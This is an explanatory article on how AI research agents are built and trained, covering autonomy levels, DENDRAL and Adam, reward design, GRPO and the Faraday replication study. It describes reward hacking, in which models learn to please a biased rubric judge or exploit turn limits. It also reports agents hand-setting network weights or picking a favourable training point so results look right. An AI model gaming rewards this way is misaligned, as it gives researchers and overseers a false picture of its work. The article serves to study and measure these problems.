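# How AI Is Trained to Conduct Science, and How Far Its Work Can Be Trusted

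## What it means for an AI to conduct science

An AI researcher is an AI system that carries out several linked stages of a scientific inquiry and decides the next step itself. Many authors call such a system an "AI scientist", though others dispute the name. Most recent ones combine a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools such as a code runner, a literature search or laboratory robots. They work in the natural sciences, mathematics and AI research itself. Programs have helped chemists interpret data since the 1960s, and in the 2000s a robot tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. Developers wrote most of the inference rules for those early systems by hand, whereas they now train systems on text and by trial and error.

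### Assisting and conducting

Suppose a laboratory receives waste water from a metal workshop and wants to know which metal ions it contains. Chemistry students learn to solve this kind of problem in their first year. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a computer simulation for testing AI systems. Like a student at the bench, the AI can add a reagent, heat the tube, measure the pH, try a flame test, or spin down a solid and pour off the liquid. The simulation calculates the resulting colours and precipitates from thermodynamic data. The sample volume is limited, so redundant tests waste it.

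Suppose that hydrochloric acid turns the sample cloudy white. Two ions on the laboratory's shortlist, silver and lead, would do this. A chemist might ask an AI assistant how to tell them apart, and learn that lead chloride dissolves in hot water while silver chloride does not. The chemist heats the tube and the solid stays, which points to silver. But some lead may have dissolved, so the chemist still has to decide whether to stop or use more of the sample to test for lead. Even if the AI supplies most of the chemistry, it is still an assistant, because the chemist chooses which hypotheses to compare, which test to run and when to stop.

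An AI acting as a researcher receives the sample, a list of permitted operations and the goal. It comes up with the two hypotheses, silver and lead, itself. It chooses to heat the sample because the hypotheses predict different results, then reads the outcome and decides whether the evidence is enough.

Whether a machine conducts science depends on these choices, not on how much of the labour it does. An analyser that adds the same six reagents in the same order to every sample does all the physical work but makes none of the choices. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) draws the same line between automation, in which AI supports a predefined protocol, and autonomy, in which AI designs and adapts the investigation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies a similar test to predictive models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. People define the problem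 for such a model, select its training data and set the measure of success, so King considers it a valuable predictor but not a scientist. A self-driving laboratory comes closer because it picks its own next experiment. However, it picks from a range of experiments that people have defined, and it may search for the best yield of a reaction without any hypothesis about why one recipe works better than another.

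Some inquiries don't need such a system. The easiest version of the ion simulation has three to five common candidates with distinct chemistry, and a fixed decision tree will find them. The hardest version has fifteen or more, several of which react alike, and the AI has to design a sequence of experiments that separates them.

### Stages and levels of autonomy

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, divides scientific work into five stages: grounding it in the literature, forming a hypothesis and a plan, experimenting with tools, validating and reviewing the results, and reporting them. Literature search, drafting, coding and bounded experiments have proved easier to hand over to AI than validating results or deciding to abandon a weak line of work.

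The survey uses a scale of autonomy across the five stages, based on who directs the work, who carries it out and who has the authority to accept the result. The last column below applies this scale to the waste water example.

| Level | Who directs | Who carries out | Who accepts the result | The waste water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: human only | People | People | People | A chemist follows a textbook scheme |
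| L1: human-led, AI-assisted | People | People, with AI help on single tasks | People | AI lists the ions that form a white solid with chloride |
| L2: human-verified, AI-executed | People | AI does substantial parts | People | AI runs the tests and proposes silver; a chemist checks the work before anyone relies on it |
| L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI, with people stepping in for exceptions | AI | AI in routine cases | AI clears sample after sample; a chemist sees the doubtful ones |
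| L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI, subject to institutional oversight and later audit | AI decides which waters are worth testing |

Even a system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript stays at L2 rather than L3 as long as a person must routinely check whether the experiments were valid and the claims new. *AutoResearch AI* assigns each system to the lowest level consistent with what it has demonstrated, and in May 2026 it found the field concentrated at L1 and L2, with some "pressure toward L3". It considers higher levels more credible in computing and mathematics, where a machine can run or check the output quickly, than in medicine or wet-lab biology, where validation takes longer and mistakes can hurt people.

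Other surveys rate the same systems quite differently. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) places two biomedical systems, Robin and the AI co-scientist, at the top of its three-level scale as autonomous partners. Robin proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug, and the AI co-scientist generates and ranks hypotheses. Yet even at that level people set the broad direction and critically evaluate the discoveries, and *AutoResearch AI* rates both systems L2 because they depend on human evaluation. Views of the yeast robot, Adam, differ even more. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, while *AutoResearch AI* classes it with the early assistance tools of L1. King led the Adam project and has a stake in its reputation, but an L1 label is hard to reconcile with a machine that selected and ran its own experiments.

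A level of autonomy therefore means little unless we know how it was defined, and it does not measure quality. King, who uses six levels based on how much people intervene, points out that a system at the highest level could produce trivial or incorrect work, while one confined to a predefined question could make an important discovery. King wants developers to report reliability, significance and risk separately. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, the newest of these surveys, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also link stages of discovery to levels of autonomy. They expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution, while people remain central to framing problems, judging critically and taking responsibility for the outcome.

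### How a present-day system works

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook requires considerable knowledge of chemistry, so a model can learn to link a white chloride precipitate with silver even though nobody entered that rule.

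Pretraining produces a program that continues text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to finish tasks. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, use a Super Mario game to illustrate the main difficulty. Finishing a level takes many actions, and it is not immediately clear which of them brought the player closer to the goal. The same difficulty arises in the ion problem. If the reward is 1 for a correct list of ions and 0 for anything else, a lucky guess after a pointless flame test gets the same reward as a well-planned series of experiments.

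By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act in repeated steps. The software that lets the model do this is called the scaffold, or harness. In the waste water example, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a description of each tool. The model outputs some reasoning and a command, such as one to heat the tube. The scaffold passes the command to the simulator or the robot, adds the resulting observation to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

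Ríos-García and colleagues put this formally. The state at step *t* is *s*ₜ = (*P*, *h*ₜ), where *P* is the task prompt and *h*ₜ the history of actions and observations so far. A policy gives the probability of each possible action *a*ₜ in that state, and the agent's policy combines one part that comes from the language model (LLM) with another that comes from the scaffold:

π_overall(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) = *f*( π_LLM(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), π_scaffold(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) )

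A rollout is one complete attempt, from the goal to the final answer. Its trace is the record of the model's written reasoning, its actions and what it observed.

Researchers can vary the model and the scaffold separately to estimate which matters more. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Both scaffolds were fairly simple loops and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so an elaborate scaffold around a newer model might matter more. Still, the wide gap suggests that an agent's scientific ability depends mostly on how developers trained its model.

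### From written rules to learned ones

DENDRAL, which began at Stanford in 1965, used none of this machinery. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had designed a mass spectrometer to look for signs of life on Mars, and DENDRAL grew out of that work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass. DENDRAL inferred the molecule's structure from those masses. A planning program drew constraints from the data, a generator listed every structure that satisfied them, and a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum to compare with the measured one.

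*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) reproduces a session in which a chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and several constraints, including a five-membered ring and no methyl groups, and the generator returns 47 structures. The builders had proved that the generator's algorithm missed no structures, so if one was absent from the list, a stated constraint had excluded it, and the chemist could find out which. The project's designers also expected the programs to record their reasoning steps.

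This openness was limited because DENDRAL offered no interactive explanations and, as its builders concede, spread a fact as simple as the valence of carbon over many subprograms. Encoding the chemistry also took thousands of hours. DENDRAL did not choose experiments, and Lindsay and colleagues thought it more realistic to help problem solvers than to do their jobs for them. That makes the program an assistant in the sense used here, though a chemist could inspect every inference it made.

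The robot scientist Adam went further. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* dates its closed-loop design to 2004 and the report of its discoveries to 2009. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but did not know which genes encode them. For each of these enzymes, Adam looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and hypothesised that a gene it found encodes the enzyme. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce that a strain without the gene should grow differently when a particular nutrient is added. Adam's robotic arms and incubators could start up to 1,000 such growth experiments a day, and its software analysed the growth curves and confirmed or rejected the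 hypothesis.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them with high confidence. The team verified three of these conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also judged one of Adam's conclusions incorrect. Adam had concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase because the strain without the gene grew as that hypothesis predicted. But the gene helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model did not include such regulation. The team could identify this gap because they could read the model. They could also consult a formal record of more than 10,000 linked elements connecting the experimental information to the observations. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, by the same group, describes a full record of this kind as a natural by-product of the way robot scientists work.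 Adam used a machine-learning method to judge the growth data, but its hypotheses and predictions came from explicit logic.

Since 2024 language models have taken over that part as well. The AI Scientist, released that year, carried out machine-learning research from generating an idea to writing the paper, and Robin and the AI co-scientist followed in biomedicine. Language models can also work across more fields than Adam or DENDRAL, which were each confined to one. Ríos-García and colleagues had the same models identify ions, infer electrical circuits and operate an atomic force microscope.

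A language model doesn't draw its conclusions from a readable list of rules. Its knowledge of chemistry is stored in its parameters, which are unlabeled numbers. An agent does leave a trace, and the actions and observations in it are as reliable as Adam's, but the reasoning is less so. DENDRAL's reasoning trace recorded the steps the program executed, while a language model writes its reasoning by predicting one token at a time, as it does all its text. Nothing in the design guarantees that this reasoning matches the computation that led to the action. King proposes combining language models with formal logic and probability to restore some of the earlier systems' openness. He argues that a purely neural system cannot guarantee valid logic or a faithful record of where its claims came from.

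### Explanation, trust and purpose

A laboratory that gives its waste water to an AI researcher can demand an explanation as well as an answer. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. It would revolutionize technology, but scientists would still want to understand how it made its predictions. Krenn has faced a mild form of this problem. His programs design quantum-optics experiments that no human physicist had found, and understanding the physics behind one usually takes weeks.

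The laboratory also needs reasons to trust a system's conclusions. An explanation does not necessarily provide them, since a clear explanation can be false. A biologist could look for the flaw in Adam's model itself, but with a learned system the laboratory needs other evidence, such as the system's record on comparable problems, an audit of its data and code, or a second experiment. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that correct answers alone are not enough, because an agent that reaches a right answer while ignoring contrary evidence can't be relied on to get the next problem right.

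It also matters what the research is for. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) suggest that scientists guide an AI at first and then let it explore on its own, including in directions that interest people less, because it may reach regions of science that human researchers never would. That could be very valuable, but it could also fill the literature with results nobody wanted, and King still thinks people are better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. The purpose of testing the waste water was to find out whether the workshop could safely discharge it. An AI researcher that reported the silver but never tested the hot liquid for lead would have given a correct answer of little use to the people who asked.

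## Training an AI to carry out research tasks

Developers who train an AI researcher by reinforcement learning must first choose a source of reward. Some research tasks have an outcome that a program can check, such as whether repaired simulation code produces the right output. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Where no such check exists, a second language model, called a rubric judge, can grade the attempt against written criteria, called a rubric. Developers can also use citation counts to reward proposed ideas, or replace a slow experiment with a learned simulator, but for computational studies they mainly choose between verifiable rewards and a rubric judge.

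### Mechanical checks and rubric judges

Scientific software lends itself to verifiable rewards because it often comes with tests and worked examples. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, turned 27 scientific codebases, including models of ocean chemistry and plasma flow, into 64 training environments with 2,812 tasks. In a typical task, software has introduced a defect into working simulation code and an agent has to repair it. A verifier then compiles the code, runs the simulation and compares each output *c* with a reference value *r*. The output passes if

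|*c* − *r*| ≤ *a* + ρ|*r*|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and ρ a relative one. With *r* = 200, *a* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, anything within 2.1 of the reference passes. Some simulations involve random numbers or flows that diverge quickly, so that two correct runs give different values. For those the verifier compares conserved quantities or distributions instead.

Defective code often gets some outputs right, and the agent should not receive credit for those. If the defective program scores *f* and the repaired one scores *s*, the reward is max(0, (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)). A repair that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 receives a reward of 0.75.

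A check like this takes little effort to repeat, and an agent cannot raise its score by describing its work persuasively. Most of the work comes earlier, when experts choose which quantities to compare and how much numerical variation to allow. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on those quantities does not prove the code is correct elsewhere. Someone must also be able to set the standard of success in advance. Their scheme lists seven types of task, including discovery, but 2,515 of the tasks so far are repairs, 295 ask the agent to rebuild missing code, and the other two ask it to make code faster.

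A rubric judge can grade work that has no single right outcome, such as a research plan or a scaled-down version of an expensive experiment. The drawback is error, and the kind of error matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score *J* as a sum:

*J* = *r*_true + *B* + ε

Here *r*_true is the actual quality of the work, *B* is the judge's bias, for instance towards long answers or answers that include assurances of their own correctness, and ε is random noise. Grading an attempt three times and averaging the scores cuts the variance of independent noise to a third but doesn't change *B*. Training can make *B* worse, because an attempt that scores well by appealing to a bias gets the same reinforcement as one that scores well through better science. Raising the reward in this way, without doing the task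 better, is called reward hacking.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and graded their answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites documented cases of models also gaming verifiable rewards, which rely on mechanical checks.

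A rubric can also fail because the question reveals the grading criteria. If software draws both from the same passage of a paper, a model can score well by paraphrasing the question. To limit this when training models to write research plans, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, take the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. By their measure, the questions still reveal 3.7% of the criteria, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets.

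### Replication as a training ground

Replicating a published result falls between repairing code and open-ended research. A paper leaves out much of what its authors did, so the agent has to work out the missing details by experiment, but a judge can compare its result with the published one. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used such tasks to train an agent called Faraday, which they released in August 2026.

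Replica is a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to regenerate the figure by running real experiments. It must also hand in its code and a write-up. It has one hour, internet access and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. Few modern experiments fit within these limits, so the agent must run the most faithful smaller version it can. It may not download the original paper, use code derived from it, or infer the data points from the rest of the text. A language model found and removed the figures, and researchers then inspected every task by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers. The other 68, held out for testing, come from papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry, materials and weather forecasting.

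The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and averages them:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's scientific claim;
- whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes;
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power;
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly.

Each task has its own rubric. One task is based on a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with an internal memory. The missing figure compares ordinary LSTMs with a version that has extra "peephole" connections from the memory to the gates that control it, and plots how much training each needs to learn precise timing. On implementation, an agent scores 0 if it trains only one version, and about 0.5 if it builds both but omits the peephole to one of the three gates. Full marks require both versions and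 several time intervals, though the agent may use fewer repetitions than the paper did.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes these rubrics without seeing the original figure, so that the criteria focus more on the paper's claim than on its axis ranges. The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It sees the original figure, the agent's code, the history of changes and the full trace, and it has ten minutes in which it can rerun the code. During training the agent sees neither the figure nor the rubric.

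Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. Its instructions are to plan experiments and interpret results but to leave all programming to Codex, which it calls as a tool, preferably in many small requests. According to an estimate cited by Falck and colleagues, GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the later stages, has about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Faraday. For most of the training, Falck and colleagues used a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini. A partly trained Faraday that had only worked with the cheaper model did better on held-out tasks when they swapped in GPT-5.5, so what it had learned was not specific to one assistant. When they trained the same 27-billion-parameter model to do its own coding, it scored lower at the same stage, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

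### From scores to training signals

A score of 0.6 may be excellent for one figure and poor for another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by comparing attempts only with other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of *G* attempts, the judge or verifier gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each attempt receives an advantage. Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *COGTRL*, print the standard formula, here without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

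*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Suppose four attempts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.122, so their advantages are about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the last two less probable. The second attempt has no effect of its own. If all four had scored the same, the model would learn nothing from the task.

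Two safeguards keep any one update from changing the model too much. The first, called clipping, stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has moved a set distance. For Faraday, this happens when the probability of a token from a good attempt has risen by 35%, or that of a token from a bad attempt has fallen by 15%. The second safeguard penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference version, usually the model at the start of this stage of training.

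Developers often adjust the formula. Falck and colleagues sample eight attempts per task and compare each with the mean of the other seven rather than the mean of all eight. In the four-attempt example, this means comparing 0.8 with 0.53 instead of 0.6. Geng and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation because their rewards tend to be close to 0 or 1. If one attempt in eight succeeds, division triples its advantage, from 0.88 to 2.65, but if four succeed, it only doubles theirs, from 0.5 to 1. Division would therefore give disproportionate weight to a lone success, which may be a fluke.

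The formula still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good decision or a detour. Falck and colleagues therefore have the judge also assign a weight to each turn, meaning one round of the model's output and the tool calls it makes. They rescale these weights so that the total over all tokens stays the same:

Σₖ *u*ₖ*n*ₖ = Σₖ *n*ₖ

where *u*ₖ is the final weight of turn *k* and *n*ₖ its number of tokens. Take an attempt with one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300, to which the judge gives raw weights of 2 and 1. The weighted total is 2 × 100 + 1 × 300 = 500, but there are only 400 tokens, so both weights shrink by a factor of 0.8, to 1.6 and 0.8. If the attempt's advantage is 1.63, tokens in the first turn now receive 2.61 and those in the second 1.31. In a below-average attempt, the same multiplication concentrates the penalty on the heavily weighted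 turns, so the method depends on the judge picking out the turns that mattered for better or worse. In practice the judge put most weight on the early and middle parts of an attempt, and more on turns that delegated work to the coding agent.

When the team removed these turn weights late in training, the reward collapsed within about 50 steps, while the run that kept them continued to improve. This is good evidence that the weights helped at that stage, though it rests on one comparison from one starting point. The first 489 of Faraday's 659 training steps used neither turn weights nor repeated grading. The team added both at step 491, after the tasks had grown from half an hour to an hour. *Dr.Credit* (2026) also uses the rubric to give intermediate turns their own credit, in this case for agents that search the literature and write reports. It reports better results than the open systems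 it compares.

Training on long tasks can go wrong even when the reward is exact. Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair two of their simulators, with limits on the number of turns and the amount of text. An attempt that hit a limit scored zero. Other attempts in its group often scored higher, so it got a negative advantage, and this penalty applied to an especially large number of tokens. In an early run, the model learned to write much shorter turns, which used up the turn limit sooner and led to more zeros. The reward rose at first, then fell below its starting point. The team fixed this by counting cut-off attempts in the group mean but not updating the model on their tokens.

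With that change, 30 training steps raised the mean reward on held-out repairs from 0.357 to 0.857 in a plasma simulator (14 tasks) and from 0.286 to 0.571 in an ocean model (21 tasks). The gains are large, but the tests were small. The instructions also told the agent which file and line to edit and what kind of edit to make, and the held-out defects came from the same two programs as the training tasks. The result shows that a model can learn from running simulations, but it does not yet show that the model could find a fault in unfamiliar scientific software.

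### How well Faraday replicates

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each running in its maker's own coding scaffold. Every agent made eight attempts per task under the same limits. By mean score, Faraday beat both rivals on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. If the three were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. Faraday's lead in score was modest, however. On the held-out tasks, its average was 6% above Claude's and 8% above that of GPT-5.5. Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks, so the 60% is the better guide to how it would do on a new paper.

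Better instructions barely raised GPT-5.5's score. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompt over 24 rounds, after reading GPT-5.5's past attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt warned against most of the faults the judge had found, such as stopping early or choosing a favourable random seed.

The team also read the attempts in which Faraday led by the widest margins. One task was to train an LSTM to produce a regular on-off signal. Training failed at first, and Codex began to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the answer and chose a point in training when the output looked right. In a materials task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran each once. These examples show what a high score can look like, but the team chose them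 for their wide margins. Across the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on scientific integrity and on fidelity to the paper's method.

All these scores come from the judge, so the case for Faraday depends on whether the judge is right. In one study, experts who had or were pursuing doctorates ranked attempts by the three agents without knowing which agent had made each one. They put Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 rankings. The study covered only cases where the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than each rival. It shows that people usually agree with the judge when the difference in its scores is large, but the team notes that it does not show that people prefer Faraday on average.

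A second study measured how closely the judge's rankings match experts' rankings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between the rubric judge and the experts was only 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. For rankings without ties, that means the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, and two experts about 65%. The 0.19 probably understates the usual agreement, because the team picked the ten tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed most with a simpler judge that used one general prompt for all tasks. But the simpler judge did almost as well, at 0.15. When the two judges ordered a pair of attempts differently, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, a lead that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.109).

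The detailed rubrics improved consistency more clearly. Two independent gradings by the rubric judge agreed at 0.66, against 0.46 for the simpler judge, and averaging three of the rubric judge's scores reduced noise as much as averaging eight of the simpler judge's. This helps training because GRPO depends on small differences within a group. However, it mostly reduces ε in the earlier formula, and a consistent judge can still be biased.

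Bias is a particular worry here because GPT-5.5 is the judge, the model behind Faraday's coding tool and one of the rivals. Faraday was trained on this judge's scores and the rivals were not, so any habit that raises those scores without improving the science would give Faraday an advantage on the held-out tasks too. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may reduce reward hacking, because there is no fixed procedure to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* suggests the opposite, although its models were judged on written answers to questions, whereas Faraday's judge can inspect and rerun code. Testing Faraday with a judge from another developer, or having experts rank a random sample of attempts, would be a better check for bias than more scores from GPT-5.5.

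The team also ran two smaller tests that went beyond one-hour replications. With up to eight hours and eight processors, Faraday outscored Claude on five of eight full-scale replications. It also outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 invented tasks, which the team describes as a weak sign of innovation. Half of these tasks applied a paper's claim to new data. The other half changed the claim, usually to its opposite, for example that a correction step in a popular training algorithm is unnecessary. If the original finding was sound, an honest experiment should contradict the changed claim, so a high score on these tasks is hard to interpret. The team had not checked the judge against human opinion on either kind of task.

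Four authors whose papers are in the collection each gave feedback on one replication. They praised parts of the work, including an inventive small-scale task and a close match to an equation in the paper. They also found a test problem that was probably too easy, a badly written passage and needlessly complicated code.

### Learning from how researchers work

Faraday learned from grades on its own attempts. Another approach is to show a model how research unfolds. Published papers are a poor source for this because they report the final method and leave out most of the abandoned ideas and changes of plan. Ordinary training does not seem to fill this gap, since Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often ignore the evidence they have gathered.

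Software projects keep a better record, because many researchers store their code in Git, which saves each change as a dated "commit". In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such histories behind some 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found usable ones for only 599. A language model read the commits in order and grouped them into research decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing a training objective. The model had to quote the code behind each decision, and software rejected any decision without an exact quotation from the stored code. The resulting record, published in October 2026, contains 13,271 decisions. Researchers kept about 76% of them to the end of the recorded history, replaced 12% and abandoned the rest.

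The team then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict a researcher's next decision from the earlier ones. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give higher probability to what the researchers had done. That probability kept rising, but the quality of the decisions the model wrote levelled off after three passes through the data. In the second stage, the model proposed several decisions for each situation, and GRPO reinforced those closest to the researcher's own. A language model scored closeness, awarding up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two for performing the same kind of action. The average score on projects outside the training set rose from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4.

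The gain is real but modest. Suppose the researcher replaced the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. Under the scoring guide, a model that instead proposes replacing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gets no points for the part of the project but two for the action, which is already more than the trained model's average. Several next steps may also be equally sensible, but the reward measures resemblance to one person's choice, so a model that proposed a better experiment would lose points.

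The same records proved useful without any training. Gong and colleagues had a language model condense 19 of the histories into written advice, then gave this to another model that had to predict early decisions in 134 other projects. The average score over the three early stages tested rose from 1.33 to 1.62. It stayed at 1.33 when the advice came from the final papers alone, and reached only 1.35 when it came from the same histories with the decisions shuffled. So the order of events carries information that the papers lack, though some of that information may be about habit more than judgement. For example, one piece of advice is that a project with data but no way of measuring results will probably define a measurement next. This helps to predict what researchers do, but is little help in deciding which measurement would be worth making.

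A commit shows what a researcher changed but rarely why. Kumbhar and colleagues try to supply the missing reasons in a system that they published in August 2026. Given a goal and some constraints, such as an eco-friendly self-healing coating for offshore use, their model writes a plan step by step. Before each step it writes a "cognitive trace", a short explanation of why the step should help. (This is a part of the model's answer, not the record of a whole rollout.)

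No collection of such explanations by scientists existed, so the team made one. Software extracted the goal, constraints and method from 4,990 papers in six fields, and GPT-4o wrote reasoning that could have led from the first two to the third. The model first learned to imitate these examples and then improved through GRPO, with another language model as the judge. The reward has three parts:

*R*_total = *R*_step + γ*R*_uplift + λ*R*_struct

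*R*_step is the quality of the steps, *R*_struct checks the format, and γ and λ set the weight of the added terms. The middle part is meant to encourage reasoning that improves the plan:

*R*_uplift = *R*_step · σ(*R*_trace − 0.6)

*R*_trace is the quality of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the steps score 0.8, reasoning that scores 0.9 gives an uplift of 0.46, and reasoning that scores 0.3 gives 0.34. The formula rewards good reasoning that accompanies good steps. It does not measure whether the reasoning improved the steps, which would require a comparison with steps written without the reasoning.

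After training, the team compared the models' plans with and without the reasoning. Plans written without it scored lower in both test fields, AI and materials science. For the version based on Meta's Llama, the score on AI plans fell from 52.6 to 49.5. The reasoning probably helps, although some of the drop may come from making a model answer in a format it had not been trained to use.

Both models in the study have only 3 billion parameters. Their plans scored 4.1 points higher on average than plans from the same models trained with GRPO on the steps alone. On AI plans, the Llama version matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored much higher, at 63.9. Four graduate students in chemistry and computer science preferred the new method's plans in 71% of comparisons, citing their completeness and clearer causal structure.

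Like the decision records, this method teaches a model to imitate good research practice, but less directly. GPT-4o worked backward from the published method to explain how someone might have arrived at it, so the initial examples lack the false starts that real scientists go through. The study also evaluated only the written plans. Nobody in it made the coatings or ran the experiments, so a plan that a chemistry student rated well may still not work at sea.

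## Training an AI to choose questions worth studying

Faraday never had to decide what was worth studying, because each of its tasks came from a well-known paper whose question other scientists had already found important. An agent with only this training could run a careful experiment and report the result honestly, even if the question were trivial, such as whether the colour of the flask affects the pH of the waste water.

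A reward for good experimental work cannot prevent this, because it compares attempts at the same question. To compare two questions, developers would want to know whether anyone could build on the answers, which may take years to find out. Scientists choose questions long before then, largely by what interests them. Bodhisattwa Majumder, a scientist at the research institute Ai2, calls this judgement scientific taste. It separates an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere. According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), present systems do not reliably make these distinctions on their own. To train a system that does, developers need a number that can stand in for a scientist's interest.

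### Curiosity, novelty and surprise

Krenn and Champion discuss several quantities that a computer can calculate for this purpose. One comes from computer games. When points are rare, developers can add a curiosity reward for actions whose consequences the agent predicts badly. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and the reward grows with the prediction error. As its predictions improve in a familiar part of the game, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on. Agents trained this way learned to play many games without using the score.

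In a laboratory, a curiosity reward would steer an agent away from reactions it can already predict, but also towards things that are unpredictable for reasons of no scientific interest. For example, a loose wire in a pH meter gives readings that the agent can never learn to predict, so it would keep being rewarded for watching them. Krenn and Champion also wonder whether this kind of curiosity is too limited. They cite the philosopher Helen De Cruz, who argued that awe and wonder help scientists escape existing patterns of thought.

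Novelty measures score an idea by its distance from what is already known. One counts the bits needed to encode the idea under the current model, so an idea the model gives a one-in-a-thousand probability takes about ten bits. Others measure how far the idea lies from known ones inside a neural network, or check whether anyone has linked its two main concepts before. Probably nobody has linked flask colour to metal ions, so the pointless experiment would do well on that last check. A small change to a known system may score poorly, even though such changes sometimes have large consequences. Some developers ask a language model whether an idea is new, which brings in the model's bias about what counts as novelty.

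Surprise is about results. Information theory offers two versions of it. Shannon surprisal is −log₂ *P*(*d*), where *P*(*d*) is the probability that the agent gave to the data *d* before seeing them. Bayesian surprise measures how much the data change the agent's beliefs:

*D* = Σₕ *P*(*h*|*d*) log₂ [ *P*(*h*|*d*) / *P*(*h*) ]

Here *P*(*h*) is the agent's belief in a hypothesis *h* before the data, and *P*(*h*|*d*) its belief afterwards.

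Take the white solid from the waste water again. Suppose an agent gives silver and lead equal odds, and expects the solid to survive heating with a probability of 90% if it is silver chloride and 10% if it is lead chloride. The solid survives, so the agent's belief in silver rises from 50% to 90%. The Bayesian surprise is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

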